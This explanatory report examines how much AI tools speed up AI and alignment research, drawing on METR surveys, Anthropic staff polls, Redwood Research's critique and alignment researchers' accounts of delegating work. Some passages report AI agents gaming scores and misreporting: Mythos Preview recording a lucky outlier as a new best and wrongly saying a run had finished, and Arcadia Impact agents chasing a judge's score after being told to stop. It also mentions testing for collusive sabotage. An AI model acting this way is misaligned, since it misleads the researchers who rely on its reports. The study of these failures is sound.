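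METR looked for signs that people were exaggerating and found that its own employees reported lower gains than any other group it examined. They may know from METR's earlier trials that people overestimate AI's help and correct for it, or they may overcorrect. They may also do different work, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean that everyone else's answers are too high.

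It also examined the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10 or more.

| Responses | What METR concluded |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public work was available, and did not show anything like the claimed gain |
| 2 | The descriptions did not fit what METR thinks agents can do |
| 1 | Agents probably did an impressive amount of productive work, but this was more a gain in speed or quantity than in value |
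| 2 | There was too little information to judge |

METR made these judgments informally. The seven extreme answers are weak evidence about the other 342 and barely affect the median. But in the only two cases where METR could compare a claim with finished work, it was confident that the person had overstated the gain.

### How a threefold gain in speed can be a small gain in value

The difference between a factor of 3 for speed and 1.4 to 2 for value fits the account in METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026). One week of work by the researcher who tests whether models cheat shows how large the difference can become.

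Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week reading, planning, discussing and writing, and another 20 building and running experiments. AI doesn't speed up the first group of tasks, but it lets her do the experiments twice as fast. It also lets her build dashboards and similar extras 14 times as fast. She never had time for those before, and now she spends five hours a week on them.

| Work | Hours before AI | Hours with AI | Hours the new work would take without AI |
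|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, planning, discussing and writing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Building and running experiments | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Dashboards and other extras | 0 | 5 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 120 |

If asked how long this week's tasks would have taken without AI, the researcher could truthfully say 120 hours. That is a speed uplift of 3, even though AI only doubled the speed of her experiments and didn't help with half of her week.

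An hour with AI gets her either 2 hours' worth of experiments or 14 hours' worth of extras. If she divides her time sensibly, the two must be about equally useful, so extras that would take seven hours by hand are as valuable as one hour of experimental work. The 70 hours' worth of extras count as 10 hours of experimental work, and with these included, her experimental output rises from 20 to 40 hours' worth. Doubling that output doesn't double the value of her work if she has no more time to plan and interpret experiments. If value is calculated as in METR's example with documents and pull requests, by taking the square root of the two kinds of work multiplied together, it rises from 20 to about 28.3, a value uplift of 1.41.

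If she gave up the extras and spent those five hours on experiments, she would produce the same value. But her week's work would take only 60 hours without AI, so her speed uplift would be 1.5. The dashboards double her speed uplift but add no more value than running more experiments would.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, set out the mathematics for any number of tasks. Let t be the hours each task takes and x the amount of each task a person does, with 0 for the time before AI and 1 for the time after. Adding up over all the tasks, and writing u for the value of the work, the three measures for her week are:

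- **Uplift on new tasks:** Σt₀x₁ ÷ Σt₁x₁ = 120 ÷ 40 = 3
- **Uplift on old tasks:** Σt₀x₀ ÷ Σt₁x₀ = 40 ÷ 30 ≈ 1.33
- **Uplift in value:** u(x₁) ÷ u(x₀) = 28.3 ÷ 20 ≈ 1.41

Economists have the same problem when they measure the cost of living. If the price of flights falls by 90% and a family starts taking ten a year instead of one, valuing all ten at the old fare would be a mistake, because the family didn't think the other nine were worth that much. Similarly, if someone never did a task by hand, that suggests it wasn't worth the time. One of the two economists cites the personal apps he started building once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. He considers the increase in value modest, though it can feel enormous because each app would once have taken months.

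Kwa lists similar work at METR, such as diagramming how the tasks in a project depend on each other and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. He argues that such work must have some value. Most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speedup on it, so if they choose to do it, work that would take an hour by hand should be at least one twenty-fifth as valuable as an hour of the core code they would otherwise write by hand.

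This depends on people spending their time sensibly, and Kwa acknowledges that they may also write code because it is fun. If the researcher's dashboards turned out to be useless, her value uplift would be about 1.22, lower than the 1.33 on her old tasks, and the measures would not fall in their usual order. The mathematics also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, which may be wrong if the most important experiments come first. Her value uplift would then be even smaller. The philosopher Toby Ord criticized METR's assumptions about utility functions, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*. Cunningham and Whitfill conceded that they had simplified, but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

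METR was surprised that its survey did not find a bigger gap between speed uplift and value uplift, because task substitution can easily produce a large speed uplift. Someone who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand has a speed uplift of 3.9, even if AI helps with nothing else. The gap may have been smaller because some people answered the value questions by thinking about speed, which METR considers a common habit. If so, the median value uplift of 1.4 to 2 is too high. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's staff surveys also count tasks they took on only because of AI.

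### Who answered, and whether they could know

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, and METR suspects that people were more likely to finish it if they had thought a lot about AI or had unusual views on using it. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, while only a fifth of Anthropic's social scientists used any coding agent weekly. Software engineers probably use agents more than social scientists do, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from who replied. But respondents who used AI more also reported larger gains, so the sample probably pushed the medians up.

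METR's employees and their contacts were far more likely to respond than people who got an email. If enthusiasm makes people more likely to answer surveys, a group with a high response rate should report smaller gains. This could be another reason METR's employees reported smaller gains, besides their knowledge of earlier trials.

Even a perfectly representative group would have to guess how the past month would have gone without AI, and fewer people now have a recent month without it to compare. In one of METR's trials, 30% to 50% of developers said they held some tasks back from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. A person who hasn't written an experiment by hand for a year may forget how quickly she used to do it, or overlook that she would have chosen a simpler experiment. Questions about value are harder to answer than questions about speed, because she has to imagine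 doing different work as well as working more slowly.

As a check, METR asked respondents how much of their salary they would give up to keep access to AI for a month, and the median answer was 29%. This seems roughly consistent with a large gain in value, but METR considers it weak evidence. METR used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate salaries, and some people said they would pay more than their whole wage. Also, most of the benefit of an employee's extra output goes to the employer. METR proposes to ask employers as well, and to take away some respondents' AI tools for a month so that the choice is not hypothetical.

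## What Anthropic's staff say they delegate

Anthropic has been asking its engineers and researchers similar questions since August 2025. Since November 2025 it has also asked some of them whether its newest model could do a junior researcher's job. The staff get new models early and use them heavily, and some do alignment research. But they are judging their employer's product, and they had to give their names in the August survey.

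### What staff used Claude for in August 2025

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 internal Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. Debugging was the most common use. 55% of respondents used Claude daily for debugging, 42% for understanding existing code, and 37% for building new features. They used it less for high-level design and planning, probably because people tend to keep those tasks for themselves.

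On average, staff said that Claude was involved in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. They gave the earlier figures from memory. Anthropic notes that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineering teams adopted Claude Code. This roughly agrees with the survey, but it also counts output, and it excludes research that doesn't end in a pull request.

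The averages are less exact than they look. Respondents to the *Claude at Work Survey* chose from five bands, such as 40–60%, instead of giving exact figures. If Anthropic counted each answer as the middle of its band, the true average behind the reported 59% could be anywhere from 49% to 69%. The productivity options also described the quantity of work done, such as "I get 40-60% more done in the same time".

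For most kinds of task, staff reported spending a little less time and producing considerably more. But some spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or understand code they hadn't written. Anthropic suggests that the people who saved time were choosing tasks whose results they could check quickly.

Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise. Multiplying that by the average share of work they did with Claude gives roughly 16% of all their work. This extra work included documentation, tests, exploratory work and interactive data dashboards like the one in the 2,000-transcript example. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to a problem. Because some of the added output is work people would otherwise have skipped, a 50% gain in output probably overstates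 the gain in value.

According to the usage data, Anthropic's Alignment & Safety team used Claude Code for front-end development (building what a user sees on the screen) more than any other team did, often to visualize data. This was only 7.5% of the team's use. The team that does the models' initial training used Claude Code mostly to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments.

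### Why 60% involvement can mean less than 20% full delegation

More than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate only 0–20% of their work. The 59% figure is higher because it covers all work that "currently involves Claude", including tasks in which Claude has only a small part. Anthropic asked separately about work that respondents "could currently fully delegate", which includes only tasks they could hand over whole.

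Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and uses Claude for 24 of them. She spends ten hours asking it questions while she debugs, eight directing it as it writes new features and reading every change, and six having it write throwaway scripts and small fixes that she would accept after a glance. Claude is involved in 60% of her work, but she could fully delegate only the scripts and fixes, which make up 15% of her week.

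If she took full delegation to mean no checking, she might count only two of those six hours, or 5%, and would still tick 0–20%. If she thought the features needed only light oversight, she would count 14 hours, or 35%, and tick the next band. The lowest band also covers both people who could hand over nothing and people who could hand over nearly a day's work every week. The answers therefore show that most people couldn't hand over most of their work, but not how much of it they could hand over.

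The sessions suggest that people were supervising less closely. Anthropic found that between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the number of messages people sent per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Task difficulty also rose, from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. But people may still have spent a long time checking the results outside the sessions, which Anthropic didn't measure.

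### Rules of thumb for what to hand over

In the interviews, people mostly said they gave Claude work that was easy to check. One said it was good for everything where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They also gave it self-contained parts of a project, and code whose quality didn't matter much. Boredom was another reason to delegate. On average, people said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. People often did very short tasks themselves, and one interviewee said they probably wouldn't use Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes.

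Staff kept high-level and strategic thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that depend on taste or on knowing the organization. In the survey, they reported the smallest productivity gains for design and planning. One engineer called the lack of context a "cold start problem". The engineer knew a great deal about the team's code that Claude didn't, and would rather do a task than spend time perfecting the prompt. Better notes or a longer memory could solve this without any improvement in Claude's judgment, but taste is harder to write down.

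Some people also delegated work outside their own expertise, such as commands for a system they rarely used. This can conflict with the rule that delegated work should be easy to check. A security engineer described a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might propose. Someone with less experience might well have accepted it. Some interviewees used Claude mainly in unfamiliar areas to save time, while others preferred areas they knew, where they could follow what it was doing. Using it in unfamiliar areas seems reasonable when the task is simple and a mistake would do little harm.

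One interviewee sent "throwaway debug or research code" straight to Claude. Code that no customer will run is low-stakes for a software company, but a bug in a short analysis script can produce a false finding. In the experiment on whether a model cheats less when it sees signs of a test, the dashboard meets nearly all the staff's conditions for delegation. The instructions for the model judge are just as self-contained, and perhaps as tedious to write, but a mistake in them could change the result without triggering an error message.

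Some staff worried that delegating the writing of code would make them worse at checking it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because people need coding skills to supervise Claude and may lose them by relying on it. Others thought they could get the skills back if they needed them, and a few sometimes worked without Claude to stay in practice. Two of Owen's interviewees had raised a similar objection in 2024.

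Interviewees expected to hand over more as the models improved. One engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which the engineer first used only for unfamiliar routes and now uses for the daily commute. Designing or planning code had already grown from 1% of Claude Code use in February to 10% in August, though these shares don't distinguish between Claude making a plan and only commenting on one.

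### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card that describes the model's abilities and safety tests. The tests are partly meant to find out whether the model could automate AI research, which Anthropic treats as a possible source of catastrophic risk. Since late 2025 the cards have included small staff polls.

In November 2025, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, to evaluate Claude Opus 4.5. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, taking notes and estimating how much more productive it made them. Anthropic then asked them whether the model could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher. Two people called it a near-complete replacement, with significant caveats, and none thought it had crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated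 research. Participants commonly complained that the model did well-specified tasks excellently but lacked a human employee's understanding of the overall goal.

The median productivity gain was 100%, or twice as much work. The mean was 220%, or more than three times as much, so a few people must have given very high estimates. Anthropic had decided beforehand to rule out the threshold if the median was below threefold productivity and fewer than half the participants saw a full replacement. Most participants would rather have lost Opus 4.5 than Claude Code, and Anthropic concluded that the software around the model contributed more to the gain than the model did.

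Anthropic changed the question for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It asked 16 staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", its entry-level grade, within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding (the software that gives a model instructions and lets it act). METR, which received the list of questions from Anthropic, reports these details in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Five people first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

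In April 2026, Anthropic polled 18 staff about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic did not follow up with the respondents.

| Model | People asked | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | Two said nearly; nobody thought it crossed the threshold | Understanding of the overall goal |
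| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Eleven said it was unlikely within three months, and fifteen did after the follow-up | METR's review gives no list |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | One said it already could; four gave it a 50% chance with three months of work on scaffolding | Managing week-long ambiguous tasks, understanding the organization's priorities, taste, verification, following instructions, and judging what the evidence supports |

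The polls are too small, and their questions too different, to show a trend. Agreement rose from nobody to one person in 18, but only the Opus 4.6 poll had a follow-up. Before that follow-up, five of 16 people had given an answer other than "unlikely", about the same proportion as the five of 18 who saw Mythos Preview as a replacement now or possibly within three months. Anthropic suspects that a follow-up conversation would have lowered the Mythos Preview numbers too.

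Anthropic's examples of the weaknesses staff named involve verifying results and judging evidence, both part of research judgment. After optimizing some code, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded an outlier as a new best result. In another session, it reported that a training run had finished because it mistook the target for the progress so far. A person checking only the final report could have accepted either claim.

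Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. It found that the contributions were real, but smaller or of a different kind than people first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Mythos Preview is no longer Anthropic's strongest model. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 did not surpass it in May 2026. Claude Mythos 5 later did, and Anthropic called it the most capable model it had ever trained. Some of the gaps in ability listed in the table may therefore be less of a problem now.

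### The poll that found a fourfold gain

The largest of these polls, in March 2026, measured output rather than replacement. Anthropic asked 130 people from across its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models, and the median answer was about four times as much. The question covered "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless", which should have excluded much of the work people took on only because they had AI. However, people working on the same kinds of projects can still add plots and reruns they would never have made by hand.

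A fourfold gain is hard to reconcile with what staff said they kept for themselves. In the hypothetical experiment, help with only building, running and analyzing could make the work at most 2.5 times as fast. So either Claude was already helping a lot with design and writing, or staff were counting how much they produced rather than how far their research had advanced, or both.

Anthropic had already mentioned a staff survey in the Mythos Preview card, with an average productivity gain of about fourfold, but did not give the question or the number of people asked. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, criticized this. Under the strict definition used in the post, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including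 meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely and gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times, or about 1.75 times for research engineering alone.

They also disagree about how much a fourfold gain would speed up AI progress. Anthropic says progress would be less than twice as fast, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and that reaching twice the speed would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research estimates the effect with a formula, where S is how many times faster people work and C is how many times more compute they have for experiments:

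Speed of AI research = S^0.55 × C^0.45

With four times the speed and the same compute, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. According to the post, two-thirds of AI progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. That is below Anthropic's limit of 2, but a speedup of about 5.3, far less than 40, would reach it. The exponents are uncertain. Values of 0.3 and 0.7 for S, described in the post as somewhat plausible, would put overall progress at about 1.3 and 2.1 times its normal speed.

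Anthropic has since accepted part of the criticism. In *When AI builds itself*, it gives the sample size and describes the question. It expects the true gain was "somewhat lower" than fourfold, because many respondents may not have considered the subtleties of the question and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still considers it plausible that many technical staff do their core work several times faster. It refers readers to the Claude Opus 4.7 system card for more on the method. The extended survey in that card was about Mythos, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, so it isn't evidence about Opus 4.7.

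Anthropic's August 2025 survey relied on employees judging their own company's product, a problem that a larger sample doesn't solve. Anthropic acknowledged that respondents may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because their answers weren't anonymous. About half had answered posts in internal chat channels, which probably attracted people with strong views about Claude. In METR's early 2025 trial, conditions such as large, familiar codebases slowed developers using AI. Anthropic replied to doubts about self-reported productivity by noting that these conditions closely matched the tasks its staff said they didn't give to Claude. Staff who choose their tasks well may save time, but nobody timed their work with and without Claude.

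Redwood Research would rather have careful answers from people who understand the different meanings of uplift than an unbiased sample of everyone. Choosing such people would probably reduce confusion about definitions, but those who think a lot about AI forecasting may have firm expectations of their own. Ideally, an outside organization would ask the questions at every AI company.

### METR's review of the case on automated research

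In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied mainly on the poll of 16 staff members to argue that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. It relied on the poll because Claude now did so well on most of the company's automated research tests that Anthropic could no longer point to failures as reassurance. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone.

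One problem was that the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered both someone who considered replacement almost impossible and someone who put it at 45%. METR recommended adding an option such as less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. It also doubted that staff could judge how much better a model might perform with improved tools, especially when they had spent little time with the model.

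The poll's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title mentioned "ASL 4", a higher level in Anthropic's safety policy, and its introduction described the poll as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The crucial question was in a table of abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic then followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR considered these issues and the small sample minor. It found no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it saw only summaries of them.

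Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five people it contacted never answered the question directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in a revised report, so it removed the objection from its updated review.

METR based its conclusion partly on its tests of the model and partly on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been public for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The second kind of evidence was not available for Mythos Preview because Anthropic released it only to selected partners. Another limit of the review was that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it removed nothing.

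METR's most important objection about delegation was that a poll about replacing researchers can miss a large change in how they work. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction, nobody would be fully replaced, but AI progress could still become much faster. Anthropic accepts in the Mythos Preview card that a model could speed up research dramatically without replacing most researchers, but considers this unlikely by default because so much talent and compute already goes into improving models. It bases its judgment mainly on what staff saw in daily use, and admits that outsiders will find that hard to check.

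Anthropic covered automated AI research again in its August 2026 Risk Report. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the report but had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

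## Alignment researchers' own accounts of delegating work

In February 2026, an alignment researcher gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, an idea for an experiment on how AI systems report on themselves. The experiment was finished about a day later and took about two hours of the researcher's time. Accounts of single projects can show what a staff poll can't, such as which decisions the researcher didn't delegate and which mistakes the agent missed.

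### An experiment in a day

Claude turned the idea into a test with two factors, each with two settings. It designed the protocol, wrote the code, generated the inputs, sent 400 requests to models, graded the responses and wrote an analysis. The researcher decided which models to test and how to grade the responses, corrected mistakes and argued with Claude about how to frame the work.

To grade 400 responses, eight copies of the agent each read the design of the experiment and then graded 50 responses. The usual method is a script that sends each response to a model judge with a short prompt. Using the agents was slower and more expensive, but the researcher found the grading noticeably better. One copy also caught a bug in how the program read the data.

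But Claude also made mistakes. It first wrote ordinary grading code, although the agreed and documented plan was to have copies of the agent do the grading. More seriously, a data problem affected 68% of the runs, and only one of the eight graders reported it. If the faulty runs were spread evenly, the other seven each read about 34 of them without reporting the problem.

A person could have found the problem quickly. Anyone who opened three of the 400 responses at random would have had about a 97% chance of seeing a faulty one, though they would still have had to recognize the fault. The two hours are therefore a bit misleading as a measure of what people still contribute, since a few minutes of that time may have determined whether the result was of any use.

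Dimitris Papailiopoulos (2026), a machine learning researcher, uses Claude Code for a less demanding task, the first test of a new idea. He used to put together a clumsy test himself or ask a student to run something short. Now he gives the question to Claude Code and gets a first answer with almost no human effort, though it may take a few days of computing time. If the answer looks promising, he can investigate further.

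A mistaken yes does little harm in this arrangement because the later work will probably expose it, but a mistaken no may lead him to drop a good question without learning that the agent was wrong. One of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 worried about this risk.

BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* recommends giving agents all the coding in a 30-hour beginner's project, so that beginners can spend those hours practising research judgment. That practice takes many rounds of choosing an experiment and being surprised by the result. The guide also recommends that beginners check the code does what they intended by asking the same model to summarize it, then asking questions until they are confident. This should expose many misunderstandings about the design, but it is a weak check on errors the model didn't notice while writing the code,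 and a beginner may not know what to ask.

### Giving agents a score to improve

Some researchers have tried to delegate most of the research process to AI agents. Under one proposal from April 2026, people would first try to turn an alignment question into a task with a score, then let an agent make many attempts to raise the score. Agents do well on long tasks when they can see whether they are making progress. In a study of which training data makes a model misbehave, for instance, the score could be the reduction in misbehaviour per training example removed.

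The proposal also compared the cost of using a person or a model to study a question, such as whether certain training environments make a model misbehave more widely. For about the price of a few hours of a person's time building environments, a model could use a billion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) to build many more. The large number of attempts would make a yes or a no more convincing. Agents could raise the score without answering the question, so the proposal suggested keeping the test data out of their reach and planting traps to detect cheating.

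Arcadia Impact has described three projects in which its alignment team delegated research to Claude agents. In each run, four to six agents received a task and a description of how they would be scored. A run typically lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred pull requests, each with a hypothesis and a result. The agents could read each other's work and see everyone's scores on a leaderboard. People chose the task and the scoring method, then read the logs.

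| Task | What the agents achieved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teach a model bundles of invented concepts without making it less coherent | Steadily better scores | Some agents spent part of the run chasing the score, and the researcher missed it |
| Give a model a hidden behaviour that survives further training | A method that worked, after the agents devised harder tests of their own | The original score was too easy, and the agents' reports became hard to understand |
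| Collect evidence that AI safety researchers are adopting Claude's opinions, and argue this in a blog post | About 150 submissions that barely changed the post | The agents chased the model judge's scores and kept doing so when told to stop |

The researcher in charge of the concept task, who knew the subject well, reported that every agent had stayed focused. Arcadia Impact found otherwise when it copied agents' conversations partway through and asked the copies what their goal was and whether they would act differently without a competition. One copy replied that it would have stopped chasing lucky scores much earlier. On the blog post task, the researcher made the opposite mistake, dismissing a repeat run completely even though one agent had spent part of it collecting and analyzing posts from an online forum for alignment research.

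In both cases, an expert misjudged work they had delegated themselves. Arcadia Impact suspects that once researchers have an impression of a run, they ask their own AI to search the logs for what they already expect. The agents' answers to questions aren't fully reliable either, since an agent could lie about its goal, but here they revealed things the researchers had missed.

Correcting the agents partway through the blog post task also failed. People asked them to try new ideas, changed how the score was calculated, and gave them a draft written by the human researcher. Each time, the agents soon went back to trying to raise the score. Arcadia Impact points out that the corrections conflicted with the original instruction to get the highest score. The researcher in February could correct Claude in conversation because Claude had no score to maximize.

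Arcadia Impact says its best runs are generally those in which agents don't prioritise the score, which raises doubts about the April proposal. The task of hiding a behaviour in a model went well because the agents reached the top score immediately and could not raise it further. Three tasks are too few to settle the matter, and agents on the blog post task were assigned a conclusion to argue for, which may have encouraged bad behaviour. But bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because repeat runs of two of the tasks, one with a different model, had similar results.

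Hidden test data and traps would help against outright cheating, but not when the score measures the wrong thing, which Arcadia Impact considers common. Someone still has to notice that problem, and in these runs the person best placed to notice it also had about 200 pull requests to read.

### Researchers who found little to hand over

Another researcher spent three weeks writing down every personal task that Claude Code or a similar tool might automate, and called the list "very underwhelming". It contained a tool for composing threads of social media posts, a quick way to add emails and links to a to-do list, and a converter for copied text, which an ordinary chatbot wrote in one attempt. The tools would save so little time that the researcher hadn't bothered to install Claude Code.

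Years before, this researcher had automated other chores, such as backing up files and downloading citations. None of the items on the list was a research task, so the list provides little evidence of how well an agent would do research. But the researcher also doubted that much of the rest of the job could be automated.

A researcher who does mathematical and conceptual work thought of several research uses for AI, including help with proofs, software to give a model the background it needs, a tool for extracting ideas from large numbers of papers, and a group of agents that searches the literature around the clock. The researcher doubted that any of these would be worth even ten extra hours of work a week, but found chatbots very helpful for reading papers and reviewing literature. Using standard tools in the obvious way, the researcher thought, already gave about 80% of the available value.

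Someone whose colleagues had begun building software without an engineer's help disagreed, arguing that most people should spend about ten hours a week learning to automate parts of their jobs, even if they get less done for now, because the skill will be valuable later. The conceptual researcher replied that models keep getting easier to use, so tricks learned today may soon be worthless. If both are right about the trend, practising now makes most sense for people who can already delegate a lot, most of whom are not theorists.

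Waiting for agents can also interrupt researchers' concentration. In the same discussion, one person said that whenever an agent worked for one to ten minutes, the wait was too short for other serious work but long enough to break their concentration. Running several projects at once would fill the waits, but that also takes mental effort. The interruptions are probably most harmful to work that requires holding one difficult idea in mind for hours. The conceptual researcher expected the waits to become less of a problem as agents finish small tasks instantly and work for hours on large ones.

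### Does theoretical work stay in human hands?

David Demitri Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, offers an explanation for this difference. He thinks how soon AI takes over a research task depends on how easily someone can check the output, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task combines. He then divides research into four kinds of work.

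| Kind of work | Example from alignment research | What Africa expected in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specification | Train a sparse autoencoder on a chosen layer of a model, with given settings | AI does nearly all of it within 6–12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Work out what a feature found by the sparse autoencoder represents | If current trends hold, people can delegate much of the empirical part by mid-2027 |
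| Formalization | Define "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | AI makes people perhaps twice as effective, with no large change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgment | Decide which research directions the field should pursue | Probably the last to go |

A sparse autoencoder is an interpretability tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that a person may be able to understand. Interpretability research includes both well-specified tasks, such as training a sparse autoencoder, and open-ended ones, such as interpreting the features it finds. Deceptive alignment is when a model behaves well in training to hide other goals.

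Formalization here means turning a vague concern into a precise question. Africa gives the example of a model's "persona", which could be defined as a pattern that the model's behaviour keeps returning to, a hidden variable that explains the behaviour, or a cluster in the model's internal activity. An agent could suggest twenty such definitions and might competently run an experiment on any of them. But if the definition leaves out what people were worried about, even a flawless experiment will answer the wrong question. He thinks a person still has to choose the definition.

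Africa's evidence is limited. Three of the five research agendas he considers say they haven't found the right precise questions, and he calls the quantitative evidence on formalization thin. He also says strategic judgment is his own team's core function, so he is predicting that his team's job will outlast others. His argument is still good, because it depends on nobody having an easy way to check a definition, not on AI being bad at reasoning. He says better ways of checking could suddenly make this work much easier to automate.

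His suggestion that well-defined mathematical work may lag behind machine learning experiments by 6 to 12 months is less well supported. The best models solved about half of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and did about as well on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. He tentatively concluded from this that well-defined theory is roughly as hard for AI as open-ended engineering. But such scores go out of date quickly. The best model scored 37.5% on FrontierMath's hardest tier when he wrote, and Epoch AI declared that tier saturated in September 2026.

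Mathematicians' experience also suggests that theory itself isn't the obstacle. Thomas Kahle, a professor in Magdeburg, asked Claude Code to translate one of his old papers into a form that a computer can check step by step. Mathematicians call this formalization too, but here the theorem and a human proof already existed. After two weeks with very little intervention, Claude Code had finished one proof that Kahle called "not entirely trivial" and started on another result.

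GPT-5.4 Pro found a new proof for a problem that Paul Erdős and two colleagues posed in 1966. A mathematician who had worked on the problem for many years was surprised that the proof did not use an approach implicit in all the work on the subject since 1935. So AI can contribute an unusual idea to theoretical work when someone has already stated exactly what needs proving.

Theoretical alignment researchers seem to delegate less of their work to AI because so much of it happens before anyone can write that statement. In the invented experiment on cheating, the researcher spent 24 of her 40 hours building, running and analyzing. A theorist trying to define "cheating" might never reach those stages. Experimental researchers need definitions too, but they spend more of their time on the work that follows.

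Africa also cites the argument that in machine learning, running many experiments can partly make up for not knowing which one to try, while in theoretical computer science it is hard to check whether an abstraction has left out something important. Partly for this reason, Anthropic chose to test its automated alignment researchers on failures that public benchmarks already measure.

Delegating experimental alignment research can still be risky. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research involves many "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", and that agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if they aren't trying to sabotage anything. Even when a safety assessment rests entirely on experiments, someone has to judge what the results show about the model's safety.

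### METR's rehearsal with more capable agents

In March 2026, Kwa (2026) described a two-hour exercise in which three METR researchers pretended to have much better agents. These agents had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 200 hours, and an 80% chance of completing 40-hour tasks. METR expected such agents in 12 to 18 months. In the scenario, everyone outside METR still had the technology of February 2026.

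The researchers played themselves and kept their real priorities. Each simulated half-day took about 15 minutes, and they filled in a spreadsheet with what they and their agents did each simulated hour. Kwa acted as gamemaster and decided how well the agents did on work that was hard to verify. The group got through two simulated days.

Most people guessed that they had achieved three to five times as much as they would have with February's tools. Kwa warns against relying on this number, since the players may have been too optimistic about what they would finish. He also works out what it would imply. The imaginary agents could handle tasks 17 times as long as the real ones, and if that makes people three times as fast, then:

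Speedup = (increase in task length)^0.39

By this formula, each doubling of task length makes people about 31% faster. The top guess of five would raise the exponent to about 0.57 and the gain per doubling to about 48%. Either way, people gain far less than the agents do.

The players' descriptions of how they spent their time are more useful than the guess. Tom Cunningham, one of the three, wrote down what he wanted and gave feedback on the results, which he compared to running a research lab. Another player spent the whole second day understanding what his colleagues' agents had built. Agents carried out ideas immediately, so players had no time to develop them first. Players also had to plan their days to have long, well-specified tasks ready for the agents overnight.

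Kwa suggests that when ideas take almost no effort to carry out, it may be better to try the best three at once than only the best one. But this makes projects more complicated, and he expects prioritizing and staying organized to become bottlenecks.

He also sketched a future project that tests whether AI systems can sabotage research together. It would take about 42 days, but only about eight hours of agents' work, not counting the time the tests take to run. The 42 days include ten days waiting for access to an unreleased model, six days for contractors to check some results, and 14 days for an AI company to review the findings. Some of these steps overlap.

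In this sketch, an agent takes three hours to build tests that would have taken at least two weeks in 2024. But the rest of the project still takes six weeks, so the whole project is only about 1.3 times as fast. This is compatible with the guess of three to five times, which referred to how much work people get done rather than how soon any one project finishes. Kwa expects researchers to run several projects at once while they wait.

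Cunningham suggested that agents could also shorten the waiting by predicting what a colleague would say about a draft, or how a survey would turn out, so that researchers could revise their work before asking anyone. This should work well for routine comments, but it would help less with the most important research results, which are often ones nobody predicted.

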